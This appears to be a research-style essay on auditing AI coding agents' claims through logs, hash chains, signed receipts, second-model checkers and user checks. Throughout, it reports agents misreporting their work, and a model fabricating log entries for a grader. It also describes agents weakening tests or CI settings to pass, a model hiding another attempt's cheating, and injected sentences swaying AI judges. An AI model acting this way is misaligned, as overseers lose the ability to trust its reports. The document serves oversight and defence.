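The harness's log is the most convenient record, since it holds the commands and their output in order. However, Claude Code keeps this log in the user's home folder, and the agent normally runs commands under the user's account, so an agent without further restrictions could edit the log. The risk is plausible, since GPT-OSS-120B invented log entries when it expected a grader to read its log of guesses.

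An agent without administrator rights can't alter the operating system's log. The log also includes programs that a script starts, which the harness records only as one command. But it normally shows that a test program started, not what the program printed.

A CI run starts from the commit, so it exposes tests that passed because of a file that exists only on the developer's computer. An agent can still weaken a test or change the CI settings in the same commit, and the service will then run the weaker check. Reviewers need to look at changes to both the tests and the CI settings.

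A signed build statement provides different information from a CI run. It need not mention tests, but it would have shown that the agent was wrong to report a fix as live while the server was running an older commit.

None of the five shows that the site reads 03/04/2026 correctly unless a test uses that date or one like it.

### What an entry should contain

Several useful fields are hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

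| Field | A false claim it would expose |
|---|---|
| Command | The agent ran six tests and reported 42, or ran a command that only prints "42 passed" |
| Directory | The tests ran in a second copy of the project, without the fix |
| Commit | The passing run belongs to an earlier version |
| Uncommitted changes | The tests passed thanks to an edit that the agent never committed |
| Dependency versions | The tests used a newer date library than the live site does |
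| Time | The last test run came before the last edit |
| Exit code | The run failed, and the agent quoted only the tests that passed |
| Hash of the output | Somebody edited the saved output afterwards |
| Hash of the files produced | The file on the live server is not the one that the tests covered |

Developers often record the commit but forget the uncommitted changes. A test runs on the files on disk at that moment, which may differ from the last commit. If they differ, the record also needs to include the uncommitted changes, or nobody can repeat the run.

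The order of events alone can show whether an agent checked its work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent from the computer of one of them, a developer at Intel. They split the sessions into episodes, each running from one user message to the next, and found 893 in which the agent had edited code. They estimate that in 23.4% of these the agent handed the work back without any check after its last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after making edits for them, and for 186 of them it ran no check in between.

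These figures depend on what counts as a check. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agent's checks. Much more often, it ran the changed program or opened the page in a browser. The researchers' first set of rules missed many such checks and put the share of unchecked episodes at 42.1%, so a company that searches its logs only for test commands will overestimate how much work went unchecked. The prototype can make work look more reliable than it is, because it records that a check ran but not whether it passed. Recording the exit code would fix most of this problem.

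A log must record the result of each action as well as the request. Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log of requests alone would show all 40 as changes to the code.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Take a log with three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

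| i | Entry e_i | Stored hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits `dates.py` | a3f1 |
| 2 | Test run ends with exit code 1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Agent commits the change | e95b |

Suppose someone changes the exit code in entry 2 from 1 to 0. A program checking the log hashes a3f1 together with the altered entry and gets, say, 1d84 instead of the stored 7c20. If the forger replaces 7c20 with 1d84, entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored hash depends on 7c20. The forger can fix that too by replacing entry 3's hash, e95b, with a newly calculated one, say 60af. The whole log is then consistent, and the false entry passes the check.

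Only somebody who kept the original e95b can detect this last forgery, so the newest hash must be stored where the forger can't change it, such as on a CI server. The stored hash also lets a reader detect whether somebody has cut entries off the end, because the shortened chain is still valid on its own. In Git, likewise, each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the previous commit's identifier, so colleagues who hold the old identifiers can see if somebody has replaced a branch's history.

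Khan and K S built a chain of 42,398 entries from the 45 sessions. When they altered one entry in the middle, their program detected the change. Checking the whole chain took about a third of a second on a laptop, so speed is not a reason to avoid using one.

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written. If the harness records exit code 0 for a run that failed, the chain preserves the error. If the agent runs the tests in a terminal that the harness doesn't log, or the logging script crashes for ten minutes, the chain is still valid but incomplete. To find missing entries, an investigator has to compare the chain with a separate record, such as the process log.

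### Signed receipts

Signing each entry as it is made can also help catch an agent that invents a run. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system in which the harness carries out each tool call and writes a receipt for it. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The harness signs it with a secret key that the model never sees. The model must then cite a receipt for each factual statement, and a program checks the statement against the receipt. This check can catch a run that never took place, because it has no receipt, or a wrong count, such as five reported results where the receipt shows three.

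Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial agent answers, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. In the design as printed, the signature covers the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts, though Basu writes that changing the count would break the signature. A checker would have to recalculate both from the saved output.

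The planted errors resemble only some of the errors that coding agents make. Receipts are well suited to catching the 45 claims in Yang and colleagues' collection that misreported a check, an action or a number, but would help less with the 235 that overstated what real work had achieved. Basu acknowledges this limit and notes that a faulty tool also produces valid receipts for wrong data.

How far a signed log can be trusted depends largely on who holds the signing key. *Assay* (2026), a system that keeps a signed log inside the repository, reads its key from an environment setting or from a file that Git ignores. An agent with free use of the same machine could probably read either. The paper's solution is to give the key to the process that executes the agent's tool calls and keep it from the agent. *Assay* and NabaOS also use the same key to sign and verify, so anyone able to check a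 receipt could forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a pair of keys, and outsiders can check its receipts with the public one. Its signing interface offers no way to sign the model's own prose, and its receipts record separately whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded.

In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's action signs a receipt for it. When an agent pushes code, the receipt would come from the hosting service and name the branch that changed, so the developer would no longer have to rely on a record from the agent's side.

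Commercial products offer less than these designs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods, Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its systems can later confirm that Claude wrote it. The signature doesn't prove that any command ran. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps an audit log but doesn't sign individual calls, and OpenAI's strict mode checks the format of tool calls but doesn't sign them.

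### What existing tools save

Entire, the tool behind the SWE-chat collection, comes closest to keeping a full session record. Its hooks capture the prompts, responses, tool calls and files touched. When the user or agent makes a commit, Entire stores the session on a separate Git branch and links it to that commit. A developer investigating the date bug could start from the faulty line, find the session that produced it, and check whether the tests ran. However, Entire can miss work that a user abandons before a commit. It also relies on what the agent's harness supplies, so anything missing from the harness's log will be missing from Entire's record.

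SpecStory's command-line program converts Claude Code's session files to text documents in the project folder, according to SpecStory's *Configure Claude Code*. SpecStory's *Overview* also describes an optional cloud service for searching them. The documents are more readable than the session files, but they are also easy to edit, so they are better for helping a team remember its work than as evidence against someone with a reason to change them.

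Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for recording who wrote code. The format marks each range of lines as written by a person, an AI model, both or an unknown author, and can name the model and link to the conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. *Agent Trace* (2026) from the consultancy Thoughtworks is more reserved, rating the format "Assess". It also notes that Git's blame command can't show whether a person or an AI changed a line.

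For the booking site, a trace could show that a particular model wrote the line that reads the month first, but not whether anyone tested that line. The format has no standard field for commands, exit codes or test results, and even the commit identifier is optional. Cursor lists judging code quality as a non-goal.

Git AI, a project now owned by OpenAI, collects similar information automatically. After the agent edits a file or runs a shell command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and labels the new lines as AI-written. At the next commit, it attaches these labels as a Git note, a comment stored alongside the commit. It scans the conversations for secrets, then stores them outside Git. An older version of Git AI's documentation lists cases where the labels were wrong, including copied code, moved files and automatic reformatting.

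Linking a line of code to the session that wrote it matters because that session may have ended long ago. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had written, and the median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. A search limited to sessions that began within ten minutes of another session's end found only six of the pairs. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format that would store a file's authorship together with the session that produced it, so an investigator would not have to match two separate records.

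Two older standards cover what happens after the agent has finished. With in-toto, each step in producing software, such as building or testing, can have a signed statement that lists its files and their hashes. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets requirements for statements that record which service built a file, from what source and with what settings. Its stricter levels require the build service to keep the signing key away from the project's build scripts. Such a statement, known as an attestation, lets a company check that the program on its server came from the commit it approved. It doesn't cover the agent's session or the quality of the source, so a build with the faulty date fix would still get a valid signature.

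### What records have revealed

The most thorough use of such records so far is *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026), a study of one program. Leith had Claude write a 21,000-line tool that works out the message formats inside Apple's software. No person wrote any of the code or tests. Leith kept the commits, the session transcripts and the agent's notes, which together covered 678 instructions and the agent's responses to them.

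The transcripts revealed errors that did not appear in the Git history. Leith identified 105 occasions when the agent wrote code and a complete transcript of the test runs survived. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests exposed a real error that the agent fixed before committing. Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and in the other three cases the agent had changed the program correctly but not updated something that depended on it. Commands and exit codes alone were not enough to count these errors, because the agent sometimes broke the code on purpose as a mutation test, which leaves the same sequence of a failure, an edit and a pass. To tell the two apart, a language model read the surrounding conversation and a person checked every case it labelled an error.

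Leith then checked what the agent had told the user. A language model split the agent's responses into statements and kept those in prominent places, such as closing paragraphs and summary tables. Two models from rival companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each judged about 3,900 of these statements, using the transcripts and the code as it stood at the time. They could also search old versions and rerun commands.

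| Type of statement | Accurate, judged by Claude | Accurate, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as a test count | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| The cause of a problem | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The figure for proposed fixes is low partly because it counts proposals that the user declined. Without those, accuracy was above 92%. But small error rates add up over a long answer. Excluding proposed fixes, between 21.6% and 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccurate statement. Leith also had a person check 400 of the verdicts, and the person agreed with at least 93% in every category.

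In one case, the agent told the user that certain functions ran "millions of times". It had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier, and the highest count was 296,681. In another, the user couldn't find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its protected workspace, then ran the same command there and got the same error. The transcript showed that every attempt to create the file had failed. Someone who read only the final message would have had no reason to doubt either statement.

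The error rates come from a single project whose owner, Leith, was unusually careful, so they may not hold elsewhere. Even Leith lost some of the evidence, having learned too late that Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A team that wants an audit trail has to change that setting before it needs the records.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) uses "receipt" in another sense, to mean a pointer from one statement to a place in an unchanging file, which an outsider can open and compare with the statement. The study tested six models on 41 invented financial questions, not on code. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when irrelevant documents surrounded the ones that held the answer. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers in the easier condition,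 but about 83% were right.

The study's most relevant case for coding agents was accidental. Sánchez was preparing the paper in Claude Code with Claude Fable 5. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but in the same tone it misdescribed one script's purpose and wrongly stated that the paper lacked a test of long reasoning chains. Sánchez noticed that the account didn't fit the design and checked the source files. A single receipt for the whole answer would have missed these errors because the tables were real, so the claims about the script and the test needed their own receipts.

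Keeping every answer also let Sánchez audit the grading. The automatic grader was consistent, but it had marked some correct answers wrong because a date or an amount was in an unexpected format. Two questions conflicted with their source documents. Without those two questions, the drop in accuracy was clear for only two of the six models instead of four. The audit weakened one of the study's findings, which is a good reason to keep a complete record. But Sánchez didn't test whether requiring receipts makes models more accurate.

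### What records cost

The most serious drawback of storing sessions is that they can expose secrets. In the 45 sessions at Intel, Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 of those records were messages from the user. The rest were the agent's own messages and commands, because the agent kept repeating secrets it had come across. Entire removes the secrets it detects before writing to its permanent branch, but it describes this as "best-effort", and its temporary branches may contain the originals. Anyone can read sessions stored in a public repository unless the team sends them to a private one.

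Khan and K S avoid the problem by keeping prompts, commands and output out of their log, and a search of the log found no secrets. Without the test output, though, a developer could see that a check took place but not which tests it ran. A hash of the output doesn't help unless somebody has kept the output to compare with it. A reasonable compromise is to store the full text for a limited time with restricted access, and to keep the short entries and hashes for longer.

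These records take little storage. The sessions from more than five months of one developer's work took up 76 megabytes, and the log without content took up 15.

Records of what an agent did also show what the person using it did. Git AI can show a named developer beside each line and calculate how much of a commit AI wrote. Khan and K S, studying their own logs, counted 195 times when the developer returned to a session after more than half an hour away. A manager could make the same count from an employee's logs. Staff who expect that may switch to tools that keep no log, and the audit trail will then lack the sessions most worth examining. An employer can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance who may open the records and for what purpose, and by ruling out their use for measuring performance.

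The transcripts also take a long time to read. The 45 sessions contained 102,233 records, more than 2,200 per session on average, and the six longest transcripts held nearly half of the data. No reviewer will read that much before approving a change to a date function. If the fields are stored separately, a short program can list every command that ran after the last edit to `dates.py`, with its exit code, so the reviewer has only a few lines to read.

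## Can a second AI model catch a false report?

A second AI model can check a report against a session record that is too long for a person to read. It does this best when it looks up the evidence for each claim separately. In the most direct test so far, such a checker caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and raised few false alarms. It would be less useful with an agent that rarely makes false claims, because a larger share of its alarms would be wrong. AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, which limits the benefit of adding more of them.

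### Checking one claim at a time

The checker first splits the report into statements that a record could confirm or contradict. For each statement, it searches the trajectory for the relevant commands, output and edits. It then judges whether this evidence concerns the same object as the statement, under the same conditions and in the same version of the code.

Suppose the agent working on the booking site reports, "British dates now work, all 42 tests pass, and the fix is live." The session record might contain the following:

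| Claim | Evidence in the record | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| British dates now work | A passing test with 25/12/2026 | Conditions: no test used a day below 13 |
| All 42 tests pass | A run with 42 passes and exit code 0 | Version: the agent edited `dates.py` again afterwards |
| The fix is live | A successful deployment to the trial site | Object: customers use a different site |

All of this evidence is genuine. A checker that asked only whether the agent had tested and deployed its work would accept the report.

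A model that sees only the request and the final message can't make these comparisons. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, so its flags didn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

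Checking the steps still didn't make the model check the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some of the replies. The model caught one of these promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. A checker for work reports therefore needs to start from the report's claims, because a general search for mistakes in the session can miss false ones.

### What FaithDetector caught and missed

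Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, with GPT-6 Astra. It looks for the kinds of mismatch listed in their taxonomy of false claims. It receives a report and the session up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

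They tested both methods on the reports they had annotated by hand, and could score 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones, so both kinds count equally even though faithful claims were almost four times as common.

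| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, among about 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

The counts in the last three rows follow from the published percentages. Let U be the number of unfaithful claims among the 2,356 total. FaithDetector caught 0.8698U, and its precision implies about one false alarm for every ten correct flags, or 0.0868U false alarms. It correctly labeled 97.76% of the faithful claims, so it wrongly flagged 2.24% of them, or 0.0224 × (2,356 − U). Setting the two false-alarm counts equal puts U between 483 and 484, and 484 reproduces all of FaithDetector's percentages.

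In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the plain prompt found no clear problem. FaithDetector can also be too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation command had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

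FaithDetector uses only the log as evidence, so it may be unable to check claims about runs that the harness didn't record. Yang and colleagues didn't score claims that they couldn't settle from the records, so the detector may do worse in daily use, where such claims will also come up. It also checks only the report, so it won't flag an accurate report on faulty code.

The test also drew on the same source as the taxonomy, the SWE-chat collection of public sessions. Yang and colleagues kept the sessions they had used for development out of the test. Because the sessions are public, the results may not carry over to private company code. They also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the scores too high. They recommend using the detector to support human review rather than replace it.

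### When false claims are rare

About one claim in five was unfaithful in this test. A more reliable agent would make fewer false claims, but the detector would go on raising false alarms about true ones. Here is what would happen with 1,000 claims if the detector's error rates stayed the same:

| Share of claims that are unfaithful | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
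|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% (as in the test) | 179 | 18 | 91% |
| 5% | 43 | 21 | 67% |
| 2% | 17 | 22 | 44% |

If 5% of the 1,000 claims are unfaithful, the detector catches 43 of those 50. It also wrongly flags 2.24% of the other 950, or 21 claims, so about two in three flags are correct. If only 2% of the claims are unfaithful, fewer than half of the flags are correct. The real figures could be worse, because a better agent's remaining errors may be subtler and harder to catch.

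Testing on a small number of good reports can hide this problem. Mohammadi's step-by-step checker raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs had faults, only 55% of its alarms would be right.

Alarms that are often wrong can still be worth having if the errors are costly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its automatic code reviewer. In their formula, the value of a comment is

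P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching an error early saves an hour, checking the alarm takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Alarms then save time overall if each has more than a 38% chance of being right. Even the 2% case meets that threshold. If catching the error would save only 15 minutes, as with a wrong count in a summary, the chance has to exceed 86%. A team could therefore show every alarm about a deployment or a security fix, but only the most certain alarms about minor details.

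OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a slow or noisy tool. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, also cites engineers' feedback that noisy comments hurt productivity and slow adoption.

### Reviewing the code as well as the report

Many teams also have a model review the code itself for faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the FaithDetector team, tested how well this works. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from public projects and 800 from one large company, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The model isn't told that there is a bug, and it succeeds if one of its first five comments identifies the bug.

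The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the public projects. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. Scores dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Large changes were also harder to review. The score doesn't measure how many of a reviewer's other comments were wrong.

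On *CR-Bench-v2*, which uses a different set of bugs, the best reviewer found only about a third of them. A team can't assume either figure applies to its own code, but it can measure its reviewer on bugs from its own history, as *CRBugBench* recommends.

The reviewers in CRBugBench mostly read and searched the code. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. This kind of review therefore overlaps little with a gate that runs the tests, so a team has reason to use both.

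### Does a model favor its own work?

Some studies have found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies didn't separate this preference from the quality of the answers, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

When models judge code, much of their apparent preference for their own work seems to be about style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one of the two solutions included a written description of what the code did, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. After the researchers put the code into a uniform style, they found no significant self-preference.

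Where the work appears in the conversation can matter more. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same code either in a new conversation or as something they had just written. In a new conversation, the models had about a 99% chance of rating a patch that passed the tests above one that failed. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch in their own conversation as in a new one.

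Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the practical remedy is to start the review in a new conversation. This may not always help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that reviews in a new conversation scored only 1.5 points higher on F1 than reviews in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance.

If the reviewer is the same model as the writer, it also has the same gaps, even in a new conversation. OpenAI uses one model to both write and review code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code that Codex had written. Developers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on Codex's. The two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways, and OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly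 effective on both.

### Does a different model help?

Bringing in a different model helps if it is good at finding the first one's errors. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming problems, then review their own solutions and each other's:

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
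|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

As a reviewer, Claude improved Codex's work, but Codex made Claude's worse. In one case, Codex replaced a working solution with a new design that failed. Part of the problem was that the reviewer couldn't run code and always had to submit a final program. A reviewer that only lists its findings can't break anything by itself, though someone may still act on a bad comment.

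Song measured only detection, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The 56.7% was also among the mixed pair's better results across repeated runs, and an unaudited program matched the findings to the planted errors.

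### Reviewers and confident descriptions

An agent's report may mislead a second model that reviews it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes asking a model to merge several attempts at a task and explain how they differed. One attempt had cheated to get a better score. The model's explanation omitted this, although the model disclosed it immediately when asked, and Greenblatt wasted time improving the merged result. He found that reviewers did better when he told them not to trust existing write-ups and named the kind of cheating to look for. When the working agent started its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes led to a more lenient review, which is a reason to have the harness start the reviewer with fixed instructions.

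Experiments show the same weakness. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), how a prompt described a piece of code affected every tested model's judgment of whether the code had a security flaw. In CRBugBench, some reviewers accepted misleading pull request descriptions.

AI judges can be misled even when they have the evidence to check a claim. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four AI judges the full record of an agent's work, along with tools to check the result. They then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but still marked the work as a failure. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually checked the work and reached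 the right conclusion before deferring to the false sentence.

An agent's own report probably has less influence than this. Judges gave more weight to a supposed expert than to another AI judge, and a note placed inside the session record had about half the effect of one in the instructions. Saying that an error was present also swayed the judge much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A claim checker could therefore turn "Fixed, all 42 tests pass" into plain questions before a second model looks for the evidence, so that the second model never sees the confident wording. Brown and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and the simple remedies they did test reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

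### How much independent reviewers would add

Defenders of AI review can reply that no reviewer has to be perfect. If several reviewers make mistakes independently, one will often catch what another misses. Similarly, under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and they err independently.

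Suppose a team had two detectors, each as accurate as FaithDetector, and their errors were fully independent. With 1,000 claims, 50 of them unfaithful, the results would be:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Unfaithful claims caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 43 | 21 | 67% |
| Either detector flags the claim | 49 | 42 | 54% |
| Both detectors flag the claim | 38 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

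The team could catch nearly every false claim or avoid nearly every false alarm, depending on the rule it chose. But the calculation assumes that the models are independent, and real models are far from independent.

In Song's main comparison, GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found, but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed, so it was about half as likely to find an error if Claude had missed it. Together, the two models found 85 of the 150 errors. They would have found about 96 if GPT-5.4's chance of finding an error had not depended on whether Claude found it.

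Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items.

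The task wasn't code review, and the correlation may be lower when models search a record for specific evidence. Still, with a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. A second model can be worth paying for, but a ninth would add almost nothing. A team would often gain more from a different kind of check, such as a script that compares commit identifiers, because the wording of a report doesn't affect the script's result.

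## What can the user check, and do users check it?

Users can test an agent's report without asking another model, and some of the best checks take only a minute or two. Most developers say they look at an agent's code before accepting it. But in experiments, people miss many errors, often because they check something other than the part that is wrong.

### Six checks, roughly in order of cost

| Check | Claim it tests | An error it would catch |
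|---|---|---|
| Compare the changed files with the request | The agent changed the right thing | It edited a list on the settings page, not the card |
| Confirm that the commit is on the intended branch | The work has arrived | It pushed to a branch the pull request didn't track |
| Read the raw output of the last test run | The tests passed | It reported "All clean" from one trimmed line |
| Rerun the command in a clean copy | The tests pass on this commit | They passed only because of a file it never committed |
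| Try the reported fault | The bug is gone | 03/04/2026 still comes out as 4 March |
| Try a case the agent didn't mention | The fix works generally | The booking form is right, but the search page still reads the month first |

The first three checks require only reading. In Git, `git diff --stat main` lists the tracked files that differ from the main branch, and a pull request's page shows its newest commit. To test in a clean copy, the user clones the repository into a new folder, switches to the commit in question, installs what the program needs and runs the command.

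One rerun can miss a test that fails only some of the time. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes an agent's test that passed in CI but failed three of the five times an engineer reran it. If a test fails 60% of the time, one rerun has a 60% chance of showing a failure, and two reruns have an 84% chance.

The order varies by project. Typing a date into a form takes a minute, but reproducing a fault that appears only under heavy traffic might take a day.

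The last check takes the most thought, because the user has to guess what the agent overlooked. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up a member's charges but ignores refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

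### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that a claim is false, d the chance that the check reveals this if it is, L the loss the user avoids by finding out now instead of later, and c the cost of checking. Without the check, the average loss is p × L. With it, the user pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses the error, which adds p × (1 − d) × L on average. The check therefore pays when

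p × d × L > c.

A user can check the claim that the date bug is gone by typing 03/04/2026 into the form. This takes one minute and would almost certainly expose the bug, so this example sets d at 0.9. It sets p at 0.2 because about one claim in five was unfaithful in the reports that Yang and colleagues used to test their detector. If a missed bug means four hours of correcting bookings, the check saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 240, or about 43 minutes on average. It would still save slightly more time than it takes if only one such claim in 200 were false.

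Rerunning the 42 tests has a d of zero for this claim but a high d for the claim that the tests pass, so users have to choose a check that fits the claim.

Reading a large change line by line might take three hours, or 180 minutes. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for d. With p at 0.2 again, the reading saves time on average only if a missed error would waste more than 180 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4) = 2,250 minutes, or 37.5 hours. It isn't worthwhile for an internal tool whose failure would waste an afternoon. For code that takes customers' payments, where an error could easily waste 100 hours, the three hours of reading would save eight hours on average.

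These numbers are illustrative, and p in particular should change with the evidence. It should rise if the agent ran no check after its last edit, which Khan and K S found in about a quarter of editing episodes. It should fall after each relevant check that passes, to

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

In the date example, one successful try with the customer's date lowers p from 20% to about 2.4%, which is a good reason to do the quick checks first.

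People already behave somewhat as the rule recommends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when checking it took less effort or the stakes were higher. But the rule depends on users estimating p and d accurately, and the evidence on whether they do is less encouraging.

### What developers say they do

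*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by the media company LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 82% said that developers at their organisation manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

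In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and gains if companies believe they are short of reviewers.

Other surveys with a commercial interest behind them had similar results. The software services company BairesDev found that 67% of developers spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, concluded that agents had moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. The security company Checkmarx surveyed 2,350 people. TechNews' *明知有漏洞照樣上線！調查：七成開發者認 AI 程式碼更脆弱，三成仍硬推* (2026) reports that 70% of developers in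 that survey said AI-generated code has more vulnerabilities, and 30% of respondents admitted releasing code they knew to be vulnerable.

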